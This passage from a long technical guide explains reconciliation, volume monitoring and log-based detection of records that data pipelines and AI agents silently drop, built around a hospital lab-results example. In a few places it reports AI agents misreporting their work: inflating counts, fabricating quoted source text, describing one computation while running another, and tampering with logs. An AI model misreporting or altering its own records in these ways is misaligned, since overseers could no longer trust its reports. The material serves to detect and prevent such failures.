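To leave a trace of every skipped record, a pipeline needs its own account of which records came in and what happened to each one. Reconciliation provides that account:

1. Before processing starts, save the identifier of every record the run should cover.
2. Give each record exactly one final outcome: processed, rejected with a reason, or deferred until somebody can deal with it.
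3. After every step, compare the saved identifiers with the identifiers in the outcome log.
4. Report any identifier that is missing, that appears twice or that nobody expected.

If nothing has gone astray, the numbers balance:

```
records in = processed + rejected + deferred
```

With the hospital's silent loop, 10,000 results go in and the program processes 9,800, rejects none and defers none, so 200 are unaccounted for. With a quarantine, those 200 are counted and the totals match: 10,000 = 9,800 + 0 + 200. Of the 9,800 processed results, 9,400 are not critical and don't belong on the wards' list, but the program must still log an outcome for each one. Otherwise, a result that the loop checked and found not critical would look the same as one it skipped.

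The comparison itself takes a few lines of code. Here `export_ids` comes from the laboratory's system, and `log` has one entry for each outcome:

```python
from collections import Counter

expected = set(export_ids)
logged = Counter(entry["id"] for entry in log)

missing = expected - set(logged)
unexpected = set(logged) - expected
repeated = [i for i, n in logged.items() if n > 1]
```

For the silent loop, `missing` would contain 200 identifiers. An engineer who looked them up would see that they all came from the intensive-care analyser, which the total of 9,800 alone would not show. Comparing identifiers after every step also helps locate the fault. If 10,000 identifiers leave the reading step and 9,800 leave the conversion, the fault is in the conversion.

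*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), a study of AI feedback on school writing, used this method when a language model annotated pupils' sentences. The researchers identified each sentence by a pair of numbers, one for the text and one for the sentence. After the main run, they subtracted the finished pairs from the expected pairs and resent the remaining sentences to the model until none were missing. If a batch kept failing, the program split it into smaller batches, down to single sentences. It logged any sentence that still failed as a final failure and stopped retrying it.

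"None missing" therefore meant that every sentence had an outcome, which was not necessarily an annotation. The expected list also contained only sentences that had passed an earlier filter, so the comparison could not reveal any that the filter had wrongly removed. The hospital would have the same problem if it made its list of identifiers after the conversion instead of before.

The reason logged for a rejection has to be specific enough to act on. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a log that recorded which required field was missing from a rejected tool call, but not what the model had written in the call. The researchers had deliberately omitted that text to keep model-written content out of the server's audit record, so for ten days of measurements they could see that a field was missing but not where the model had put the value instead.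 In the hospital's log, "unreadable: 6.9 mmol/L" would similarly be more useful than "unreadable", but it would put patient data in the log, which would then need the same protection as the results.

### Duplicates that hide losses

Some pipelines compare only totals, which is easier than comparing identifiers but can miss skipped records. Suppose the hospital's program skips the 200 intensive-care results and, after a network fault, requests a page of 200 other results twice and processes both copies. The totals would still match because the 200 duplicates offset the 200 missing results.

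| Comparison | Expected | Found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 10,000 results | 10,000 log entries | Nothing is wrong |
| Identifiers | 10,000 different results | 9,800 different results | 200 are missing and 200 appear twice |

The two faults cancel exactly in the total. The ward list would contain about 8 critical results twice. A nurse might notice the duplicates, but she would have no reason to connect them with missing patients.

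The numbers would rarely match this neatly, but duplicates often accompany losses because an interrupted connection can cause both. A program that sends a request and gets no reply can't determine whether the request or the reply was lost. It may do the work twice if it retries, or record work that never happened if it treats the request as successful.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this by deliberately interrupting or replaying agents' tool calls that added alerts, updated tickets or changed the state of a case. Three simple versions of the software that ran the calls each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials. The full version repeated none. It gave each action a fixed identity, which the receiving system used to recognise repeats. Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

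Xu also tested a version that kept the fixed identities but did not check with the receiving system after a crash. It created no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. The full version checked the receiving system's records and resolved all 100. Xu wrote the software, the receiving system and the test, and built the trials from only 24 cases, so the results are more useful for showing how the mechanism works than for predicting failure rates elsewhere.

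### Acknowledgements between health systems

Hospitals exchange results and orders as messages, often in a format defined by the standards organisation HL7. The receiving system returns an acknowledgement for each message. According to HL7 Australia, the acknowledgement includes the original message's control ID, so the sending organisation can reconcile its messages with the receiving organisation's acknowledgements by comparing IDs.

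The type of acknowledgement determines what the comparison proves. An accept acknowledgement confirms that the receiving system has safely stored the message and that the sender need not send it again. An application acknowledgement comes after the receiving system has processed the message. Suppose the laboratory sends 400 results to the ward system, which stores all 400 but can't file 8 of them because it doesn't recognise the patient numbers. The laboratory gets 400 accept acknowledgements. If it doesn't also wait for application acknowledgements, its totals will match even though 8 results are still in a queue, waiting to be filed.

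HL7 also describes a simpler arrangement in which a system sends only one acknowledgement. The system may send it after putting an order in its input queue but before entering the order in its database. The standard assumes that the system maintains the queue as carefully as the database, which was not true of VA's unknown queue.

HL7 also warns that neither side can expect a message to persist after the acknowledgement. A sender that deletes its copy when it receives a storage confirmation could have nothing to resend, or even compare, when somebody discovers the gap. The sender should at least keep the identifiers until the receiving system confirms that it has filed the result.

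Temple University's lecture notes on network design also make the general point that confirming a message's delivery is of little use, because the sender needs confirmation that the receiving computer acted on it. Even an application acknowledgement, which can confirm that the ward system filed a result, cannot confirm that it filed the result under the right patient or that a nurse has seen it.

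Proving that each receipt is authentic does not show whether any are missing. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue cryptographic receipts for agents' actions and that a log store them for the agent's owner. If the log returns only 10 of 20 receipts, all 10 pass every check, and the owner can't tell that the others are missing. One remedy in the paper is to send every receipt to several independent logs and query them all, so that no single log can hide a receipt.

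### Comparing the final list with the source

An end-to-end check compares the final output directly with the original source. At the hospital, someone could take the laboratory's 10,000 results, select the critical ones by a separate method and compare their identifiers with the wards' list. They would find 500 critical results in the laboratory's records but only 400 on the list. This check would also catch results logged as processed but removed by a later step, such as the join with the bed table.

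The separate method must not share the original program's fault. If the checking program uses the same `float` conversion and the same `except` line, it will skip the same 200 results and confirm the list of 400. A program that uses the laboratory's critical flag, or a person reading the original values, would not make that mistake.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes such a check for a simulated economy. One validator checked each run as it finished, and a second, written in a different programming language, recalculated every main figure from the exported data. The change in each simulated agent's money had to equal exactly the sum of its recorded transactions. If the export cut off some of an agent's transactions, that agent's account would not balance, even if the town-wide total looked correct.

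Of 19 types of check, 17 passed on all 91 runs. One of the remaining checks compared two records of the language models' token use, and it failed on 18 runs. All 18 used gpt-oss, which produced some malformed replies, and only one of the records counted the tokens in those replies. The mismatch was harmless once the researchers understood it, but they would not have seen the omission in either record alone.

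An end-to-end check takes more effort than comparing identifiers, because somebody has to redo part of the work. It shows that results are missing but not where the pipeline lost them, so it complements the checks after each step.

Neither method helps much if "processed" means only that the program reached the end. *FilingLoop* (2026) tested agents that revise company filings in response to reviewers' comments. Two versions of its system each completed 379 of 380 tasks, but the revised filing failed at least one requirement in 364 of the completed tasks for one version and 360 for the other. Comparing the number of tasks assigned with the number completed would have shown only one problem for each version. To be useful, the log would need to record a tested outcome for each requirement.

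### A hospital dataset that had to match its monthly totals

Han, Shu and colleagues (2026) applied reconciliation to real clinical records in *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset*. They used ordinary code, with no language model, to combine 39 monthly Excel files on infections patients had caught in a Chinese hospital. The files had 14 different sets of columns because staff had added columns and changed the spelling of headings over the years.

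The researchers made the program raise an exception when it met a column heading outside their list of 87, instead of dropping the column. It also raised one for an untranslated Chinese value or an unknown risk factor. For each month, they compared the number of rows in the cleaned data with the total on the hospital's original summary sheet. In the final version, all 39 months matched, for a total of 1,240 infections.

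Han and colleagues report that the monthly comparison caught two early bugs during development. This shows that the check can find real faults, but it is little evidence of how often it does. They don't describe the bugs, had no way to count any that the check missed, and did not compare their program with one that lacked the check. The data came from a single hospital and averaged only 32 infections a month. They recommend that every hospital pipeline for research data include such a comparison. That seems sensible to me, but the logic of the check supports it more than these two bugs do.

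The comparison also used totals, so a lost infection and a duplicated one in the same month would have cancelled out. Comparing patient or case ID numbers before the program removed them for privacy would have revealed both errors.

A matching row count doesn't show whether information is missing inside a row. In the study by Han and colleagues, the program split a free-text field into 19 risk factors, and two reviewers checked a sample of 120 infections by hand. For most factors with any cases, the program had to find mentions in the text, and its recall for these ranged from 92% to 100%. So for at least one factor it missed about 8% of the cases that the reviewers found, although every row was present. It also found no patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, in a group with a median age of 68 and many chest infections. Perhaps staff did not record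 the disease in that field. The researchers acknowledge that their check covers only what staff wrote down.

### Sampling when no list exists

Free text has no list of identifiers for the things it mentions. The hospital can count its 1,000 clinic letters, but nobody knows in advance how many allergies they contain. A person could find out by reading every letter, but then the language model would be unnecessary. It takes less work to have a person read a random sample of letters in full and check that every allergy in them appears in the extracted list.

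The sample has to come from the input because, as the nurse's check of 50 entries showed, a finished list can't reveal what is missing from it. With a sample from the input, the chance of finding a loss follows from a short calculation. Let q be the share of input records that have suffered a loss. One randomly chosen record is intact with probability 1 − q, and n such records are all intact with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one loss is therefore:

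```
P(at least one loss found) = 1 − (1 − q)^n
```

For q = 2% and n = 149, this gives 1 − 0.98^149, or about 95%. The necessary sample grows quickly as losses become rarer:

| Share of records with a loss | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the earlier example, Model A missed 55 of the 300 allergies. If no letter mentions more than one allergy, 5.5% of the letters contain a missed allergy, and reading 53 randomly chosen letters would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

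Finding no loss in 149 letters does not prove that the list is complete. If 1% of all letters had a loss, a random sample of 149 would include none of them 22% of the time. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every loss in the sample. If she overlooks half of them, and 2% of all letters have a loss, she has only a 78% chance of finding one. Earlier studies of AI-written notes suggest that even doctors overlook many omissions, so the reader should write down the allergies in each letter before looking at the model's list.

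The sample must also be random. If someone checks the first 149 of the hospital's laboratory results and the file starts with the outpatient clinics, the sample may include nothing from intensive care. Drawing a few results from each analyser would work much better, because the loop skips everything from the intensive-care analyser and a single result from that machine would expose the fault. This approach suits losses that depend on the source of the data, as many in the previous sections did. It has no advantage over an ordinary random sample when losses are rare and scattered evenly across the records.

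### Checking the agent's computation

An agent can receive every record and still leave some out by writing the wrong query. Dutta and Moharir, who audited database agents, ask for a record of the computation that meets seven conditions. It must state explicitly what the agent computed, contain a query that runs, and refer only to tables and columns that exist. The operations must match the user's request, and running them again on the same data must give the same result. The answer must follow from that result, and a reviewer must be able to inspect the entire computation record.

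Dutta and Moharir propose that the agent describe its intended computation in an "execution contract" before it queries the data. At the hospital, the contract could specify that results without a matching bed stay in the table with an empty ward. A program could then reject a query that uses an inner join, because the join would drop those results. They also recommend that the agent normally write the contract before it sees any values, so that it can't change the plan afterwards to fit a plausible answer. They did not test this recommendation.

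Their test of the contracts, on the 100 database questions described earlier, is inconclusive. With contracts, 45.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers came from a computation that failed the checks, compared with 55.0% when it wrote the query directly. The 95% confidence intervals (25.6% to 67.2% and 31.5% to 76.9%) overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The checker also rejects some valid queries because it can't recognise that they are equivalent to the reference query, so the true share of unsound computations may be lower.

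A third prompt asked for a plain-language summary before the query. With this prompt, the answer, query and summary were consistent in only 67% of cases. The model sometimes described one computation and ran another, so a reader can't rely on the description alone.

The experiment compared the agent's query for each question with a correct one. A hospital usually has no correct query to compare against, so it could check only whether the agent's query matches the contract. If the agent misunderstood the request, the query and the contract could contain the same mistake. The hospital would still need the laboratory's list of identifiers to find records missing from the database.

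### Keeping the count outside the agent

Suppose the hospital asks the agent to reconcile its own work. The agent counts the 9,800 results left after the conversion and reports "9,800 received, 9,800 processed", so the totals match. It could also take the figure of 10,000 from its instructions and report that, as the coordinator did earlier. In both cases, the hospital is checking one of the agent's numbers against another.

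Ordinary software can make this mistake too. In the study of the database agent, the program that launched the tests logged 48 completed runs in one minute when none had taken place. It was logging the runs it had requested. The researchers found the error using a separate record of the events in each run, and based their analysis on that record.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, measured how well different checks detect gaps in an agent's record. Two small models did eight simple financial reconciliation tasks three times each, for 48 runs in total. He then deleted tool calls from the records and applied four checks. The table shows how many of the 48 records each check flagged:

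| Check | Complete record | First call deleted | All calls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do repeated runs agree? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the record have the right format? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Are all the required tools present? | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Does it match the dispatcher's record? | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The dispatcher, the part of the harness that runs the tool calls, had made its own record of each call as it finished. The repeated runs still agreed perfectly after the deletions because they had all lost the same calls. An empty list of calls is also in a valid format. The check for required tools missed half of the damaged records because tools were optional in half of the tasks.

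Comparison with the dispatcher's record revealed every deletion, but the test was easy because Khatchadourian deleted the calls only from the other record. He points out that the comparison would miss a fault affecting both records. If a forgotten limit makes the hospital's program read only 300 of the day's 400 results, both the harness and the agent will record 300. The expected list therefore has to come from the laboratory, which creates the results before they enter the pipeline.

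Asking an agent to look for problems still helps. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, gave agents messy datasets with known traps, including sources that an agent might drop without saying so and data that covered only part of the period or population. Claude Haiku 4.5 warned the user about 74% of the relevant problems by default. It warned about 90% when it had to plan the task and name its input files first, and later check its answer.

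Retries after the agent checked its own answer accounted for only 6% of the improvement in task scores, while planning accounted for more than half. During the check, the model had its answer and the result of a format test, but did not run anything on the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest adding tests that run on the data. The routine did not help two weaker models. The percentages are approximate because the researchers detected warnings by searching for keywords.

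A separate log is unreliable if the agent can tamper with it, as with the transcripts in the Hugging Face attack. In Xu's experiments, the full version of the software gave each log entry a cryptographic code that depended on the entries before it. This version detected all 89 confirmed alterations, while a version without the codes detected none. An agent that could read the secret key could still forge the codes, so the key has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

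Because of these safeguards, Xu's full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. On the slower of his two computers, it ran three operations a second, so the hospital's 400 daily results would take a little over two minutes.

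## Detecting gaps when the expected total is unknown

Reconciliation needs a list of the records that should arrive, and often nobody has one. A hospital doesn't know in advance how many referral letters other clinics will send it this week, but it can notice that far fewer came than usual. A volume monitor automates this by learning the normal count and raising an alarm when a new count is too far from it.

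Suppose the hospital in the running example can't get the laboratory's list of identifiers and can count only the results its own program reads. Suppose also that the program read about 400 results a day until a software update stopped the intensive-care analyser from sending plain numbers, and that it now reads about 392.

### Control limits

The simplest volume monitor is a control chart. It takes daily counts from a period when the pipeline worked, calculates their average and standard deviation, and sets limits three standard deviations ("three sigma") above and below the average. A count outside the limits triggers an alarm.

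If results arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, so the hospital can work out the lower limit from the average alone:

```
standard deviation = √400 = 20
lower limit = 400 − 3 × 20 = 340
```

The alarm would almost certainly go off if a failed connection lost 100 of the hospital's results in a day, but it would rarely go off if only 8 were lost. A working pipeline falls below 340 results by chance about one day in 1,000. One that loses 8 results a day would do so about one day in 300, so the hospital would wait about ten months on average for an alarm.

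Averaging over several days reduces the noise. The average of n daily counts has a standard deviation of 20/√n, and a loss of 8 equals three of these when:

```
n = (3 × 20 / 8)² = 56.25
```

The hospital would therefore need about 57 days to detect the gap. The pipeline skips 4 critical results a day, so the wards would have missed 228 by then. Even then, the chance of an alarm would be only about one half, because the expected average of 392 is almost exactly at the limit.

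### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each day separately:

```
S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + k − count)
```

The reference value k lies between the normal count and the reduced count the hospital wants to detect. While the pipeline works, most counts exceed k and pull the sum back towards zero. A lasting loss of records makes the sum climb, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold.

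*Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave*, which used this method on emergency-care data from the 2009 influenza pandemic, has a formula for k when the counts are Poisson. The researchers were looking for rises, so the sum above is the reverse of theirs. For a fall from 400 to 392:

```
k = (400 − 392) / (ln 400 − ln 392) ≈ 396
```

If the program reads 389, 401 and 378 results on three successive days, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) goes from 7 to 2 to 20. With a threshold of 200, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once in 1,000 days by a standard approximation, the same rate as the control chart's lower limit. But instead of taking ten months to detect the loss, it takes about 43 days on average, during which the wards would miss about 170 critical results.

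*Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* uses cumulative sums to detect small changes over time that standard control charts can miss. It reports that the method was effective for changes its team considered clinically important, but that they had not formally assessed how useful the alerts were.

### Counting each source separately

The loss is small only in comparison with the hospital's total. The intensive-care analyser's own count falls from 8 a day to 0. In a Poisson distribution with an average of 8, the chance of a day with no results is:

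```
P(0) = e^(−8) ≈ 0.00034
```

An empty day would occur by chance about once in 3,000 days, so even one is suspicious. The chance of two in a row is about 1 in 9 million.

A standard three-sigma chart would never flag a drop in a Poisson count that averages 8, even a drop to zero. The standard deviation is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, which puts the lower limit at about −0.5, and no count can fall below that. For small counts, the monitor has to calculate the probability of such a low count directly.

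When California's certificate expired, a separate count for each laboratory would presumably have shown Quest's results stopping on the first of the five days.

### When counts vary more than the model assumes

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* used four daily counts from nine emergency departments in King County, Washington. The last column shows the standard deviation each count would have if it were Poisson:

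| Daily count | Average | Actual standard deviation | Poisson standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory illness | 60 | 16.0 | 7.7 |
| Influenza-like illness | 35 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Asthma | 10 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Pneumonia admissions | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

If the hospital's total also varied twice as much as the Poisson model predicts, the lower limit would drop to 280, and averaging would take 225 days instead of 57. Extra variation would affect the analyser's count less. If that count had as much extra variation as the asthma count and followed a negative binomial distribution, which is common for such data, a zero would occur by chance about one day in 500.

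Some extra variation follows a pattern that a monitor can learn. Suppose the hospital's 400 results a day averages out 460 on weekdays and 250 at weekends. A single lower limit of 340 would raise an alarm every weekend and usually miss a loss of 100 results on a weekday. Separate averages solve this, with lower limits of about 396 for weekdays and 203 for weekends. For seasons and long-term trends, Hafen, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Syndromic surveillance*, split the daily counts from 76 emergency departments in Indiana into components and modelled each one.

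Leaving low-volume days out of a monitoring chart is simpler, but faults on those days can go unnoticed. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a dashboard for a shingles vaccination alert whose chart of daily response rates omits weekends because so few alerts appeared then. That chart would not show a fault that affected only weekend alerts.

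### Many alarms and losses from the first day

Monitoring each source separately creates more chances for false alarms. If the hospital watches 300 combinations of analyser and ward, and each has a one-in-3,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, it can expect one about every ten days. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may stop looking. Requiring two empty days in a row would practically eliminate such alarms, but it would delay detection by another day, and 4 more critical results would be missed. An analyser that averages one result a day would need eight empty days to provide the same evidence as one empty day from the intensive-care machine.

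These calculations all assume that the monitor's averages come from a period when the pipeline was working. If the pipeline has skipped the analyser's results from the start, the averages already reflect the loss, and staff would also take the reduced counts as normal. If the monitor keeps updating its averages, a later loss that lasts long enough will lower them until the reduced counts no longer stand out.

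The hospital needs information from outside the pipeline to find a loss that was there from the start. It could check the sources in the output against its inventory of analysers, or compare the number of results with the number of blood samples nurses recorded.

### Checks on content

A monitor can also track what the records contain, such as the share of empty values. If the pipeline keeps unreadable results as rows with an empty value, the total stays at 400 but that share jumps from near zero to 2%. This check would miss records lost in the silent loop, which drops the whole row.

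The mix of sources is a better check for the loop, because the intensive-care analyser's share of the results falls from 2% to zero. How busy the hospital is also affects shares less than counts. Shares still need separate weekend averages, because outpatient clinics close at weekends while intensive care stays open.

The critical share falls from 5% to 4.08%. Ordinary daily variation is larger than this, but the change still becomes visible much sooner than the fall in the total:

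| Monitored figure | Normal | With the fault | Days until the average shifts by three standard deviations | Critical results skipped by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 400 a day | 392 a day | 57 | 228 |
| Critical share of results | 5% | 4.08% | 13 | 52 |
| Results from the intensive-care analyser | 8 a day | 0 a day | 2 | 8 |

The share of critical results changes quickly because half of the skipped results are critical, but a random loss would not change it. The share can also change when no results have been skipped, for example when a new clinic sends many routine samples.

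Different checks suit different faults. *Anomaly Detection in Endemic Disease Surveillance Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* compared ten models on malaria data and found that one was best at detecting sudden rises, another at declines, and a third at a change of direction in the share of positive cases.

### Clinical alerts that stopped appearing

Some of the best evidence on volume monitoring comes from clinical decision support software, which checks patients' records and shows doctors alerts, such as a reminder that a test is due. When an alert fails to appear, doctors can easily assume that nothing needs their attention.

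Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One affected an alert for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. The alert was supposed to appear if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert.

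Patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, but the alert would not have fired for them in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore stayed normal for a year and then declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he tried to show the alert to others and it did not appear. Staff fixed it the next day, more than three years after the code had changed.

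To estimate how many alerts were lost, the researchers fitted a model to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for long-term growth and the difference between weekdays and weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but only 23,519 appeared, a shortfall of 9,774. Fewer than 9,774 patients missed a reminder, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

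The researchers then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. One that recommended lead tests for two-year-olds stood out at once. It had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued normally. Somebody had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values to accept, so no child met them. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts.

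Somebody had later removed the conditions, so the hospital learned of this fault only after it had ended. The manual change log had no entry for either edit, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

By contrast, users complained immediately when, after a software upgrade, the system issued many unwanted alerts, including one recommending a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced a malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users and only 6 from reports on the alerts' performance. The survey went to a professional mailing list and does not represent all hospitals. People also found most of the failures in Wu's study, but users mainly report problems they can see.

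### Finding broken alerts from their volume

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for malfunctioning alerts at Oregon Health and Science University. One reviewer inspected graphs of 226 alerts, covering up to five years, and picked out 21 that looked odd. On investigation, 4 were confirmed as malfunctions, 8 were expected changes, and 9 remained unresolved, partly because the system overwrote old versions of the rules.

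Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four cases. In three of them, alerts had disappeared or nearly so. For example, staff switched off an influenza vaccination reminder after each season, and twice nobody switched it back on because the responsible analyst was on leave. In the fourth, alerts about heart medication at least doubled, and nobody could explain why.

The researchers also tested control charts, which could handle only the 154 alerts with a stable enough history. The charts flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that the reviewer had found suspicious, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 29%. The suspicious alert they missed normally appeared fewer than ten times a day, a range in which three-sigma limits work poorly.

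Both percentages compare the charts with one reviewer's visual judgment rather than with confirmed faults. Some of the 44 other flagged alerts may have had faults that he overlooked, and some of the 18 were not faults. The charts' averages also covered the whole period, including any time when an alert was broken. A live monitor with a verified baseline could avoid this problem.

Gradual losses may need a different method from sudden ones. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, applied six statistical models to four alerts with known faults. Five of the models detected the faults in the lead-test alert and a vaccination alert, while the sixth detected the slow decline of the amiodarone alert. Four known faults are too few to rank the models, and testing on known faults does little to show how many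 false alarms a hospital would get from hundreds of working alerts.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar causes across organisations and record systems, including changed codes and software upgrades. A hospital could therefore check its alert volumes more carefully after a code change or software upgrade. None of the volume studies measured how many patients were harmed by missing alerts.

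### Detectors that read agents' logs

An agent's harness can log every tool call, so a monitor can examine more than the number of records. Ye and Lin (2026, *Fidelity Is Not Enough*) built such a monitor at the chip maker Infineon for an agent that extracts values from electronic component datasheets.

Researchers noticed that one model gave correct values without ever opening the datasheet, so its runs would have passed a check of the values alone. A setting meant to guarantee well-formed answers had prevented the model from calling any tools, and it had made up the source text it quoted. The researchers later found that their prompts had been leaking the answers, which may explain why the values were right.

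Ye and Lin's detector has two rules. It flags a run if the agent never opened the datasheet, or if the agent opened it but never searched the text or extracted a table. To test the rules, they withheld the tools for opening the datasheet in 25 runs and the tools for searching it in another 25. The detector flagged all 50, but Ye and Lin acknowledge that this result was almost certain, because the planted faults removed exactly the calls that the rules check for.

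The detector raised no false alarms in 207 normal runs, but many runs repeated the same task with the same model, leaving only 74 distinct combinations of task and model. If each combination counts as independent, the same arithmetic as for a random sample of letters shows that the false-alarm rate could still be as high as almost 4%. If only the 25 different tasks count as independent, the limit rises to about 11%.

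A second test used faults the rules were not designed for. In 100 runs, the agent could call all its tools, but they returned either nothing or the text of a different datasheet. It answered in 8 of these runs, always wrongly, and in 6 of them it had accurately copied from the wrong datasheet. The rules can't catch such a run because they check only which tools the agent called. Comparing the agent's quotations with the correct datasheet revealed that it had used the wrong document, though exact matching could also reject a correct answer that paraphrases its source.

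Live use has added little evidence so far. Of the 126 jobs the service had handled, 17 had the new logging and 14 could have triggered a flag, but none did. The live service also uses somewhat different rules from the tests.

The hospital's agent would satisfy both rules if somebody adapted them to laboratory files, because it opens every file and calls every expected tool. Reconciliation after each step would catch the loss, but somebody would have to anticipate that type of fault.

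### Language models and statistical detectors

A language model that reads the whole log might recognise faults that nobody has written a rule for. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), using 250 logs that each contained one of ten planted faults, such as a failed tool, a slow reply or an altered tool response, and 25 logs without a fault.

Small models named the type of fault correctly in 13.6% to 19.2% of cases, and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 24.8%. Guessing among the ten types would be correct about 10% of the time. No model identified both the type and the location in more than 22% of cases. A model that noticed a problem but named the wrong fault would score zero, so these figures may understate how often the models would have given a useful warning.

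Some faults left an explicit error in the log. Others, such as an altered response, could be detected only by comparing the log with one from a normal run. When the models also received the log of a fault-free run on the same input, they recognised oversized responses up to 55 percentage points more often, but the second log did not help them recognise a bypassed safety check. A hospital would rarely have a fault-free run on the same day's results, though it could compare the log with logs from earlier days.

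*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could find faults in coding runs while the runs were in progress. It used logs of real runs, edited so that one step appeared to use an outdated version of a file. With false alarms limited to 5%, the detectors caught 6.1% to 12.2% of 82 planted faults, compared with 2.4% for random guessing.

A detector that catches 12% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would raise mostly false alarms when few runs lose records. For example, if 10 of 1,000 runs lost records, it would flag about one faulty run and 50 sound ones.

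However, the result is weak evidence about real faults. The editing left a mark in the logs, and a simple rule that checked only for this mark found every altered step. A detector could therefore have scored perfectly without identifying the fault itself, and Zhao and colleagues do not count the test as evidence.

They also tested detectors on finished logs of runs that had succeeded or failed naturally. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best detector reached 0.850 on coding tasks but only 0.665 on customer-service tasks. The runs failed in many different ways, so these scores don't show how well a detector would find a run that skipped records but otherwise finished normally.

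## Stopping, withholding and escalating

Suppose reconciliation now tells the hospital that today's list rests on 392 of 400 results, and that the other 8 came from the intensive-care analyser. The hospital still has to decide what to do about them. It has several options, and it can combine them:

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault may clear by itself, like a dropped connection | It wastes time if the fault is permanent |
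| Repair | Someone knows the cause and can test the correction | A bad repair replaces a missing value with a wrong one |
| Quarantine, and release the rest with a stated gap | The other results are sound and useful | Somebody has to work through the quarantine |
| Withhold one figure or statement | The gap makes that figure or statement unreliable | The user gets no answer to that question |
| Halt the run | The fault may have damaged results that look sound | Sound results arrive late too |
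| Call a person | A patient could come to harm before anyone reads a report | Frequent calls lose their effect |

The right choice depends on the kind of fault. In their recovery rules for a monitoring model, Kaynar and colleagues recommend one or two retries after a timeout and none after a refused permission. For malformed or partial data, they allow one retry, after which the agent should treat the data as unavailable.

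*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes building this kind of matching into the software that directs an agent's steps. The software infers the type of failure, picks one of eight responses and stops when it exhausts a set budget of attempts, time or cost. On 100 tasks with planted faults and only one recovery attempt allowed, it succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for plain retries. The software can recover only from types of failure that its designers defined in advance, so the test provides little evidence about unforeseen ones.

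A retry would not help the hospital. A programmer could repair the code by having it delete the unit, but it would have to check the unit first. Otherwise, if another analyser reported a glucose level as "45 mg/dL", which is dangerously low, the code would read it as 45 mmol/L, which is dangerously high.

### Why a limit on the error rate fails

Many pipelines stop when the share of failed records exceeds a fixed limit. With the rule "stop above 5% errors", the hospital's run would finish every day, because only 8 of 400 results (2%) fail. Over the 25 days it would lose 100 of the 500 critical results, or 20%.

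Even worse, the rule would allow a run to lose all 500 critical results, because they make up 5% of the total and losing only them would not exceed the limit.

Lowering the limit to 1% would stop the run every day and hold back the sound results too. It would also stop the run if 8 routine vitamin D tests from an outpatient clinic were unreadable, although those could safely wait until the next day. A single percentage can't distinguish these cases because every record counts equally toward it.

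Separate limits for each source work better, because the intensive-care analyser has lost all 8 of its results. The hospital can also estimate how many critical results are missing by multiplying each source's number of missing results by its usual share of critical ones. About half of the intensive-care results are critical, so the 8 missing results probably include about 4 critical ones. Eight missing results from the other machines would include about 0.3 on average. If nobody knows a source's usual share, it is safest to assume that every missing result could be critical.

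### Rating failures in advance

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which failures need the most protection. They list the ways a system can fail and score each from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, applied the method to health data, using published studies, technical standards, incident reports and expert judgement. Two of their ratings are relevant here:

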